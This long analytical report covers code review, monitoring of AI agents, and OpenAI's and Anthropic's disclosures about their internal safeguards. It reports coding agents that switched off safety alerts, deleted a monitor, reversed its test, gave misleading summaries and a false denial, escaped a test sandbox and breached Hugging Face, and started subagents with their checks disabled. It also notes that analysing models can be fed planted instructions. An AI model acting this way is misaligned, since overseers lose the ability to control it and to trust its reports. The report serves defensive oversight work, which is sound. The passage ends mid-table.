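1. The reviewer has no stake in whether the change goes in.
2. The author does not control the reviewer, and cannot choose, instruct or punish them.
3. The reviewer can see the full context, including the surrounding code, the reason for the change, the test results, and who or what wrote it.
4. The reviewer can block the change, and the author cannot overrule them.

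Many reviews that satisfy a two-person rule fail at least one of these conditions.

| Reviewer | No stake | Not under the author's control | Full context | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate with the same deadline | No: a delay hurts both | Partly: the author can often ask someone else | Usually | Yes, at the team's expense |
| A subordinate reviewing a manager's change | No: the manager affects their pay and promotion | No | Perhaps not the real reason for the change | Formally, but at some personal risk |
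| A model reviewing its own output in the same conversation | No: it is judging its own work | No: author and reviewer are the same | Yes, but with the author's mistaken assumptions | Only if the platform enforces its verdict |
| A randomly assigned engineer from another team | Mostly | Yes | Often not | Yes |

A teammate can judge well whether the code works but is in a poor position to delay a release. A teammate who knows the code and an outsider who looks only for harm could both review sensitive changes, though the outsider would need time to learn the context. Trębacz and colleagues found that context also matters for AI reviewers. OpenAI's model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

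Someone outside a manager's reporting line should review the manager's changes. Some reviewers in Newman and colleagues' study normally gave senior authors' code less scrutiny, which is risky when the author is senior enough to do serious damage. An AI reviewer does not depend on the manager for promotion and can make criticism easier to deliver. One developer described telling an author that the AI was complaining about the code, "it's not me".

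However, whoever writes an AI reviewer's instructions controls it. OpenAI lets teams adjust its reviewer through a file in the repository. An author who can edit that file could tell the reviewer to ignore certain faults, so the file needs an independent owner. Anthropic's reviewer fails the fourth condition by design because, according to Anthropic's documentation, its findings neither approve nor block a change, and a person still has to act on them.

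Bodkin and colleagues propose a further check for AI research, in which independent auditors would select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If those people could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. Bodkin and colleagues warn that auditors can have conflicts of interest too, for example if they rely on the company for income or access. They favour mandatory outside audits in which the company does not choose the auditor.

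### Do models judge their own work leniently?

The layout of the conversation makes a large difference to how a model judges code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge code and other actions both in a new conversation, where the work was presented as a user's submission, and in the conversation where it appeared as the model's own output.

In one test, comments that researchers planted in a repository led models to write insecure code. The models were five times as likely to approve the resulting change when it appeared as their own earlier output. Models were also worse at telling good code from bad when they wrote and scored a change in a single response. A working change then received a higher score than a faulty one 89% of the time, compared with about 99% when the scoring took place in a new conversation. Giving models more time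 to reason did not reliably help.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias was strongest when the model judged work it had just produced in the same conversation, so a team can remove much of the bias by opening a new conversation for the review.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models favour their own code by having them choose between two programs without being told who wrote them. Claude seemed to prefer its own code, but much of this was a preference for code with written explanations. When only one program had an explanation, Claude chose that program 84% of the time if one of the two was its own, and 76% of the time if both came from other models. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, preferred other models' programs. After the researchers standardised the code, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own.

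A model that reviews its own code in a new conversation has no new knowledge, so it may still overlook the same faults. OpenAI uses one underlying model to write and review code, and watches for signs that the reviewer has become less effective on the model's own work. Code authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written code and 53% of those on human-written code, which OpenAI considers similar. But this comparison leaves out any fault that the model missed both when writing and when reviewing. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when it had less computing time. A reviewer from a different developer is less likely to have the same blind spots, although models trained on similar data may still share some.

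### One malicious change in 3.65 million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a day and one change a year is malicious. Its detector flags 80% of malicious changes and 1% of harmless ones. In a year:

- changes: 10,000 × 365 = 3,650,000
- false flags: about 1% of 3,650,000 = 36,500
- real flags: 80% of 1 = 0.8

The chance that a flag is real is 0.8 / (36,500 + 0.8), or about one in 45,600. Staff checking flags would see 100 a day and wait an average of 15 months for a real one, and by then they might dismiss it out of habit.

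The table shows what would improve these odds. The second check is hypothetical and forwards 90% of the real flags it receives and 1% of the false ones.

| Detector | False flags a year | Real flags a year | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 36,500 | 0.8 | 1 in 45,600 |
| Detects every malicious change | 36,500 | 1 | 1 in 36,500 |
| False alarms cut to 0.03% | 1,095 | 0.8 | 1 in 1,370 |
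| Original detector, then a second check | 365 | 0.72 | 1 in 508 |
| False alarms cut to 0.03%, then a second check | 11 | 0.72 | 1 in 16 |

Reducing false alarms greatly improves the odds that a flagged change is harmful, whereas even perfect detection hardly affects them. A second check helps only if it uses new information, because rereading the same lines would tend to repeat the first check's errors.

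*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes how Datadog added such a check. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates those it flags, looking at the author's account, earlier commits and the libraries involved. On 690 test changes, this reduced false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy to 99.86%. The one remaining error must therefore have been a malicious change that the system missed. The stronger model only examines changes that the first one flags, so the first has to flag changes even on slight suspicion.

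A cheap first screen also saves money. Anthropic's reviewer costs $15 to $25 per review on average, so using it on all 10,000 changes would cost at least $150,000 a day.

Trębacz and colleagues say a finding is worth raising when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose each flag takes an engineer 15 minutes to check, at $100 an hour. Checking all 36,500 flags would cost about $912,000 a year. With a 0.8 chance of catching the malicious change, and assuming the engineer recognises it, the checking pays for itself only if the change would have caused more than about $1.1 million in damage. Stolen model weights or a hidden fault in a widely used assistant could easily cost more than that, but a fault in an internal test page probably would not.

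The company should therefore check flags in order of possible damage. It can hold a flagged change to the build pipeline, the message filters or the training data until someone investigates, and let a flagged change to the test page go ahead in the meantime. The calculation depends heavily on how common harmful changes are. If a faulty coding agent submitted one every day, about one flag in 126 would be real, and the original detector would already be useful.

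With one attack a year, the company cannot learn the detection rate from experience, because a year without a real flag might mean nobody attacked or the detector missed the attack. The company can instead plant harmless imitations of malicious changes, as Datadog's security testers did, and remove them before release. If the detector flags 80 of 100 planted changes, its detection rate for changes of that kind is probably between about 72% and 88%. Sending the planted changes through the whole process also tests whether tired staff still investigate the flags.

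## OpenAI: coding agents that removed safety monitoring from code

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI coding agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary programming work inside the company. The monitoring looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. One agent switched off alerts to the security team. The other deleted a monitor from a program and then denied it. OpenAI said both had considered keeping the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). OpenAI listed no outside party as affected (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

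### 3 October: alerts that reached nobody

A researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack into tasks for evaluating models. To prevent leaks, the researcher told the agent not to send any messages while searching Slack.

The job included a misalignment monitor, which stalled because it could not save the reasons for its findings to a database. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), the researcher asked the agent to send the findings elsewhere and rerun the job. The agent passed the repair to a subagent, a second agent working under its instructions.

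According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), both agents at first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts, and the subagent warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts off. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists and changed the program so it could not save any result unless the alerts were off.

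The monitor kept recording findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had gone out, which was accurate but left out the important part. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that 82 messages in the conversation came between the researcher's instruction and the agent's new interpretation of it.

### 6 October: a monitor deleted and a test reversed

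Three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy a serving path from another pull request and leave the user's existing tools unchanged. A serving path is the part of a program that carries requests to a model and returns its answers. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor, even temporarily.

The code that Astra was copying had no monitor. When Astra handed the work to a subagent, it weakened the requirement, asking only for monitoring "as appropriate" to that code. Both agents took this as permission to leave the monitor out. The subagent deleted the monitor's settings and the code that connected the monitor to the program. It also replaced the test that checked for the monitor with one that required the monitor to be absent.

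Astra reported that the work was complete and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra answered, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI classed the answer as false, though it might be narrowly defensible if the monitor had been present but not "enabled".

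OpenAI found each change on the day the agent made it, but its systems did not automatically stop either run. It rated neither change P0, its highest severity level and the only one that pages the security team immediately. Under this scale, an agent can cut off the security team's alerts without triggering an immediate page.

### Which monitoring the agents changed

According to Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026), which cites The Next Web, OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams said that the agents had altered monitoring in the code they were editing, while OpenAI's monitoring of the agents themselves stayed on. He was correcting many headlines, such as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), that suggested the agents had escaped supervision. Williams said that the monitoring of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,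 would be much harder to disable. SMARTmania explains that this monitoring runs in the service that handles the model's requests, where the agent cannot reach it.

The distinction matters less when the edited code will run other agents. OpenAI had already seen several cases in which an agent launched a new job with monitoring switched off. The company could still see what the first agent did, but not what happened inside the new job.

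In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron* describes the monitor as a model that read each agent's reasoning and actions within 30 minutes of the end of a conversation. In its first five months it covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one run in 10,000, raised moderate alerts that people had to review, and none reached the most serious level.

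A broader measure gives a much higher rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied AI judges to 8,600 transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its authors' own coding agents. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the judges found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, they found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done. These rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the models, users and definitions of severity differ. But at the SWE-chat rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would have severe cases of weakened oversight in about 190 of them.

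OpenAI described a larger monitoring system on 29 October. An AI reviewer now checks internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads more of the history and can run code in isolation to test what happened. For sensitive jobs, a further automated step compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

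OpenAI tested the new system on its worst known incident. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on that evaluation. When it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that no outsider has validated the replay. The test also favoured the system, because OpenAI had expanded it after studying the same incident. A real case in September is better evidence. Monitors caught, within 15 minutes, a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

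### Over-persistence or a tendency to avoid monitoring

OpenAI said "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior" but offered two possible ones. The first is "benign" over-persistence, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents may have put too much weight on finishing the task and not understood why the monitoring mattered. The second is that the models tend to avoid misalignment monitoring in particular and look for reasons to justify it.

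The circumstances fit over-persistence fairly well. The monitor Sol removed had stalled the job, and the one Astra removed was a difference between the user's code and the code it had to match. Williams also said that OpenAI had not yet seen a model remove monitoring while openly stating an aim contrary to people's wishes, but he worried about how readily models make changes that weaken oversight, whatever the reason.

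Eagerness to finish explains some details less well. Each agent had either reached the right conclusion or received a clear warning before it acted against it. Astra's denial is also hard to explain this way because the migration was already complete, though a model might deny a mistake to make its work look successful.

The agents' written reasoning is useful but limited evidence of their motives. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI took this as a sign of better alignment, which its other tests also suggested. Some of the drop could still be because Astra's reasoning contained less evidence for a monitor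 to detect.

OpenAI plans to investigate by running paired evaluations, restarting agents from the same point many times to see how often they make the same choice, and examining the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation might give an agent the same migration twice, once with code to copy that lacks a safety monitor and once with code that lacks something equally inconvenient but unrelated to oversight, such as a billing log. If the agent dropped the monitor in 24 of 200 runs and the billing log in 10 of 200, over-persistence would no longer be a sufficient explanation, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Similar numbers in both versions would suggest that the agent is careless with anything that gets in its way.

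A company can control such changes before it knows which explanation is correct, because removing a required monitor without permission breaks the rules either way. The explanation matters more for deciding how far to trust the agents' own reports and whether one agent should review another's work on monitoring code.

### Why the reversed test matters

Programmers write automated tests to catch later edits that break something important, and the platform can refuse to merge a change that fails them. The table shows what happens when one author can change both the program and its test.

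| Program | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor present | Monitor must be present | Pass |
| Monitor removed | Monitor must be present | Fail |
| Monitor removed | Monitor must be absent | Pass |
| Monitor restored later | Monitor must be absent | Fail |

Astra's change created the situation in the third row, so a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have seen nothing wrong. A reversed test is worse than a deleted one because, as the fourth row shows, an engineer who later restored the monitor would see the test fail and might conclude that the monitor was the mistake.

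The security team, or another group that does not depend on the task being finished, should therefore be the named owner of both the monitoring code and its tests. The platform should also run the main version's tests against the proposed code, and ignore the author's edits to the tests until the owner approves them. Astra's change would then have failed, as in the second row.

File ownership does not stop an agent from writing a new serving path that never calls the monitor, because the agent need not change any file that the security team owns. The system that starts jobs has to catch this, much as Google's Borg refuses to run programs that do not meet their policy.

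### OpenAI's two responses

OpenAI first gave Auto-review, an automated reviewer that it requires for all internal use of Codex, specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-review was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, so in October it either missed the two changes or did not recognise them as attempts to do this. Specific instructions should help, as they do with human reviewers, but AI reviewers still miss many faults, and this one has to judge whether a harmless-looking edit weakens oversight.

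The second response depends less on judgement. OpenAI plans to require a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the monitoring is adequate) for each category of job. Its systems will automatically stop any job that lacks the required monitoring. Mynavi News reported on 23 October that OpenAI was still developing this.

The stopping rule will need a precise definition of working monitoring. On 3 October the monitor was running and saving its findings, so a check that only looked for a running monitor would have passed. A better check would send a harmless test finding through the monitor at the start of each job and at intervals afterwards, and stop the job if the alert did not arrive. The rule also has to allow for exceptions, since evaluations of weaker models, such as GPT-6 Luna, do not require monitoring, according to SMARTmania. The launching system should use the model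 and the type of job to decide whether an exception applies, rather than rely on the agent's claim.

OpenAI had earlier lost audit logs through an ordinary configuration error. In November 2025 it split a large service into smaller ones and failed to set an option that one of them needed to publish customers' audit logs. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring of the logs, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in their number. It learned of the loss from customers and opened an incident on 19 February 2026. An alert for when logs unexpectedly stop would help whether a person or an agent caused the problem.

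### Checking an agent's summary against the commit

People who delegate work to agents often read the summary and skip the code. In October, none of the three statements the agents made to people reliably described what had changed.

| What the agent told the person | What it had changed |
|---|---|
| Sol: no messages had gone out | Emptied the lists of alert recipients and made it compulsory to suppress alerts |
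| Astra: the migration was complete | Removed the monitor and reversed its test |
| Astra, when asked: it had not removed an enabled monitor | The same changes |

Asking the agent again is a poor check because the second answer comes from the same source as the first. A separate program can compare the old and new versions of the code and list every deleted safety component, changed test and changed alert recipient. The user should see this list beside the agent's summary, with links to the relevant lines. The program also has to read the settings log to catch changes to live settings.

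The audit log should also include instructions between agents. Astra received an absolute rule but passed on a conditional one, and an investigator can find that change only if the company keeps both messages. A safer design attaches fixed restrictions to the task, so that every subagent receives the original wording. An agent that thinks an exception applies would then have to ask a named person, who can grant it in writing.

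### How OpenAI decides what to disclose

OpenAI published the October cases under a process it had announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The process followed criticism of the company for not disclosing an incident on an old German wiki for software developers. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the wiki, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident and chosen not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* gives the company's reply that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

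Under the new process, any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines for the three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
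| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed date |

The disclosure on 20 October came 12 weekdays after the first incident and 10 after the second. If the targets count from the day of discovery, OpenAI met the 12-day target for both incidents but would have missed the six-day target. This is much faster than before. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that one of the six cases OpenAI released with the framework dated from October 2025, so the public learned of it about 11 months later.

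OpenAI says that its reports describe individual incidents and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. It also decides which cases to publish, although it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The greatest weakness is that one reporting track has no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), this track is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, and would have included the Hugging Face attack. Such cases take longer to investigate, and publishing too early could expose an unfixed flaw, but they are also the cases where people outside the company most need a prompt warning. OpenAI could set a deadline for a short first notice without promising a full report by then.

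## Anthropic: recording and analysing all AI development work

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic (2026) calls this "eyes on everything" in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. At ByteDance, according to the former colleagues, the evidence of sabotage was spread across several places for months before anyone put it together.

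Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, adds that the AI should look for training data or methods that conflict with Claude's constitution, the published description of how Claude should behave. The policy lists the goal among its safeguards for the stage when models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will reach this stage as soon as early 2027, so if the system is delayed, it might not be ready in time.

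The goal was still open on 19 October 2026, when Anthropic updated its roadmap with news of several other goals but not this one. Anthropic had set the same date, in the same words, in the May version. It writes of "moving toward" the state in the roadmap, but says in the policy that it will "achieve" it. A partial system could therefore satisfy the roadmap, and much will depend on which activities the company counts as critical.

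### Connecting the records

Such a system has to collect records from repositories, training clusters, data stores and deployment tools, and then make sense of them together:

1. It copies each record promptly to protected storage and puts all the records on one clock.
2. It matches identities. The same engineer may appear under a name in the repository, under a number on the cluster, and elsewhere only as the owner of an agent or a service account (a login for a program).
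3. It follows files by their hashes, so that renaming or moving a checkpoint does not hide where it came from.
4. It links each event to an approved purpose, such as a planned experiment with a named owner.

Suppose an engineer, Dana, has the job of compressing a finished model. Over two weeks, five logs record the following.

| Log | Entry | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Access requests | Dana gets access to the model's weights for a week, with a colleague's approval | She needs them to compress the model |
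| Data store | Dana's coding agent reads some customer-support conversations and saves a file of 300 examples | Agents prepare small data files all day |
| Training cluster | A service account runs a 40-minute job on the model | The account runs hundreds of short jobs |
| Repository | A reviewed commit changes which model file the release tool uses | The compressed file has a new name |
| Deployment tool | The new file is ready for release under the original model's approval | The company treats compression as a minor change |

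The system finds that Dana instructed the agent and created the service account, so all three identities trace back to one person. The hashes show that the job trained the model on the agent's 300 examples and produced the file awaiting release. The approved purpose was compression, and nobody approved new training data. Users are about to receive a model that evaluators never tested. Two colleagues approved parts of the work without seeing the rest.

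Dana may be innocent, since compression usually lowers a model's quality somewhat and a little further training can restore it. The system should therefore hold the release and send Dana and the project's owner a query about the 300 examples, which someone could read in an hour or two. Combining logs also helps with false alarms, which outnumber real detections when attacks are rare, because each log adds new evidence.

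The purpose of an action is the hard part to record. If staff must justify every job, they will type "experiment" and the records won't show why jobs were run. It would be better to require a purpose only for actions that involve finished weights, shared training data or a release.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists several projects the company considered in February that would have made this work easier. One would have put all use of its models, including in research, behind controlled software interfaces, so that nobody handled raw weights and every use could be logged in one place. Another would have modelled the normal behaviour of each user and service and flagged departures from it. A third would have continuously vetted staff in high-risk roles. Anthropic chose two other projects, a mock high-security research environment and a method of checking which weights produced an answer.

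### What the Risk Reports admit

Anthropic describes its existing controls in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. According to the February *Risk Report* (2026), people had to review code before it entered the company's shared codebases. These reviews covered most of the important code for developing models and running infrastructure, but only some research code. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) guesses that people no longer do most code review at Anthropic, based on a passage in the August report about the company's AI reviewer.

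Supervision of agents while they worked was weaker. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks its user before running an unfamiliar command. The February report says this check failed against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because users stop paying attention when nearly all the requests are harmless. Most users also let the agent change code without asking.

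A second employee had to approve each request for access to weights. Limits on outgoing data made it slower to steal files of several terabytes, and privileged cloud logins expired every hour. But Anthropic says these protections do not extend to "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access, not skill, it would include the people best placed to tamper with a model, such as Dana.

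Anthropic also has models read records of its internal agents' actions some time afterwards. The table compares how the two reports describe this monitoring. The August figures come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the report, and from passages that thezvi quotes.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | All output with written reasoning from the most common agent tools, for most users |
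| Fuller check, including prompts | Not separate | 25% of possibly impactful actions by common coding agents, and 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use |
| Transcripts that researchers read | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |
| Admitted gaps | Some tools not covered, and no test of the whole process | Some agent use not covered, and simple ways to switch monitoring off |

If the system picks requests independently at a rate of 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that the fuller check reads none of the requests from an agent that makes 100. At a rate of 25%, there is a 6% chance that it reads none of the impactful actions from an agent that takes ten.

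Filtering the flags is another weak point. In February the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, and a second model filtered out the common false alarms. The monitor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the filter. By August it had results for both stages. According to thezvi, the filter reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tests it also removed most of the real cases. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

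In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one subagent deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

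Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Records can help a company find problems even if nobody reads them at the time, but it finds them late. In 2026 Anthropic learned that a misconfiguration had let its models reach the open internet during four cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company discovered one case from January in August. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, noted in a letter that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would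 ever have caught the incidents.

### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this involved roughly 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the log of what the filters would have flagged.

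Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts that were not deliberate safety tests, and according to ai.rud.is the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also reasons that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges. Both points are reassuring, but the search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed.

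The February Risk Report, published during the gap, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August Anthropic raised the February rating to low. No one could have detected the gap from the log of flags, because the log is empty whether the filter is switched off or finds nothing.

To tell the two apart, a central system should require a filter result for every exchange, even if the result is "nothing found", and compare the number of results with the number of exchanges. Contractor traffic with no results at all would then have raised an alarm on the first day.

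The records also need to cover vendors' systems. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only a few customers. They could access that model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### A check that found nothing

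Under a separate goal, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its post-training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. Post-training data consists of the examples and rewards that shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. The check found nothing that existing review had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later re-run flagged nothing, and Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October.

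Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, since every check takes staff time. But this one looked only for egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, and sampling can miss rare items. If someone planted 250 harmful examples among 10 million and the company sampled 10,000, there would be a 78% chance that the sample contained none of them, and even a perfect detector would then find nothing. Planting test examples, as Datadog's testers did for code, would show how much the check misses.

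The contractor gap is a reason to keep some overlap. A second check seems useless until the first one stops working without anyone noticing. Running the second check a few times a year would keep much of its value. The July version of the policy gives "eyes on everything" the same task of finding training data that conflicts with the constitution, so the finished system may bring the check back.

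### Controls that bind the chief executive

Anthropic also recommends measures for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone. One is that, once AI can automate AI research, even malicious insiders with the most access possible should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic's own plan for that stage covers insiders in general but does not mention the CEO.

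It is hard to say who could run such controls. A security team that reports to the chief executive can monitor everyone else, but the chief executive can overrule it or reassign anyone who objects. Engineers with the most system access can alter the logging system itself.

Outside reviewers do not depend on the chief executive for promotion, but they see only what the company gives them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic chose the contents of a private document, which included an internal review and some monitoring results. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers models that have reached the stage of automating AI research and the report's redactions hide important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors, can also ask for one, but had not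 done so for the August report.

A reviewer who comments on a report every few months would also find tampering late. An evaluator working inside the company could read the logs as they arrive. Anthropic has committed to embedding such evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support their funding, access and independence.

Unlike reviewers, the board can dismiss a chief executive. Under Anthropic's policy, directors receive quarterly updates on reports that staff have broken the policy. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, at least one director must receive it. The policy does not extend this rule to reports about the chief executive, although it easily could. Directors have little time to read logs, so they would need their own technical adviser and alerts that bypass management.

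A custodian outside the company could also hold evidence of what the logs contained. Every evening, the company would send the custodian a hash of the day's records combined with the previous day's hash, much as each Git commit includes its parent's ID. The custodian could not read the records, but if an executive later had an entry deleted, the remaining records would no longer match the hash. This takes little work, but it does not detect events that someone keeps out of the log, so the custodian should also receive a count of records from each source and ask about sudden drops.

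The hashes should probably come first, because they make the other two arrangements more trustworthy. An evaluator can then check that the logs are complete before relying on them, and take any problem to a director. The company could still end the whole arrangement, so the contract should require the board's consent for that.

### Objections to watching everything

Close monitoring intrudes on staff and sometimes on customers. As of February, a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of monitoring, some because they worked with user data that the monitor could not yet protect well enough. Under the policy, staff must also be able to report violations anonymously, but a system that records everything could reveal who opened the reporting form, so the reporting channel should stay outside the system. Searching a named person's records should require a second person's approval,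 and the system should log the search.

The central store would also be valuable to a thief, who could learn from it where the weights are, who can approve access to them and which activities nobody monitors. Anthropic left details of its monitoring weaknesses out of the public August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. Anthropic could reduce the risk by storing only who did what and when, and retrieving the contents of messages and files only after an activity is flagged. But then the AI would miss any threat that is visible only in the contents.

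The model that analyses the records may itself be compromised. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models, so tampering with shared training data could affect both. An attacker could also put instructions for the analysing model to follow in a file or commit message. The policy warns that AI systems at this stage might manipulate much of the evidence about their safety.

Simple rules can handle some of the checks without a model's judgement. In Dana's case, a program could match the hashes and detect the missing approval for the training data. For the checks that need judgement, a model from another developer could recheck a sample. If that model's weights are public, Anthropic could run it on its own machines without showing the logs to a competitor.

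Under the policy, the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". In 2026, Anthropic finished the goal on automated testing of its safeguards almost three months early. It postponed part of its advanced security research from May to September, and it retired the constitution goal after doing less testing than it had intended. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) admitted errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

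The policy requires each Risk Report to discuss any roadmap goals Anthropic failed to meet. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, about six weeks after the deadline for "eyes on everything".

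## Checking that the served model is the approved one

Development records can show which checkpoint a company approved, but not which weights its servers are currently using. The simplest way to verify this is to check the model's files. Checking the model's answers takes more work, but it can reveal changes that leave the files untouched.

### Signing a model's files

A large model usually consists of several weight files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for signing all of these together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature covers a manifest, which lists all the files and their hashes. The signature is kept in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the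 model.

With Sigstore, a free public signing service that OMS supports, the process works like this:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file and writes each file's name and hash into the manifest.
2. It signs the manifest.
3. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but no edits.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

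The log helps when someone steals a publisher's login. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that creates and checks these signatures, users can confirm that a signature is in the log, and publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make. A thief who signs a poisoned model therefore leaves public evidence, but this helps only if the publisher checks the log. Companies can instead sign with their own keys, without using the public log.

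The announcement gave the specification no version number, but the signature files carry the label v1.0. The software has its own numbering.

### One swapped file

Suppose a company signs an approved model. Someone with access to its storage then replaces one weight file with one from a model they have trained further. The hashes below are invented.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash at loading |
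|---|---|---|
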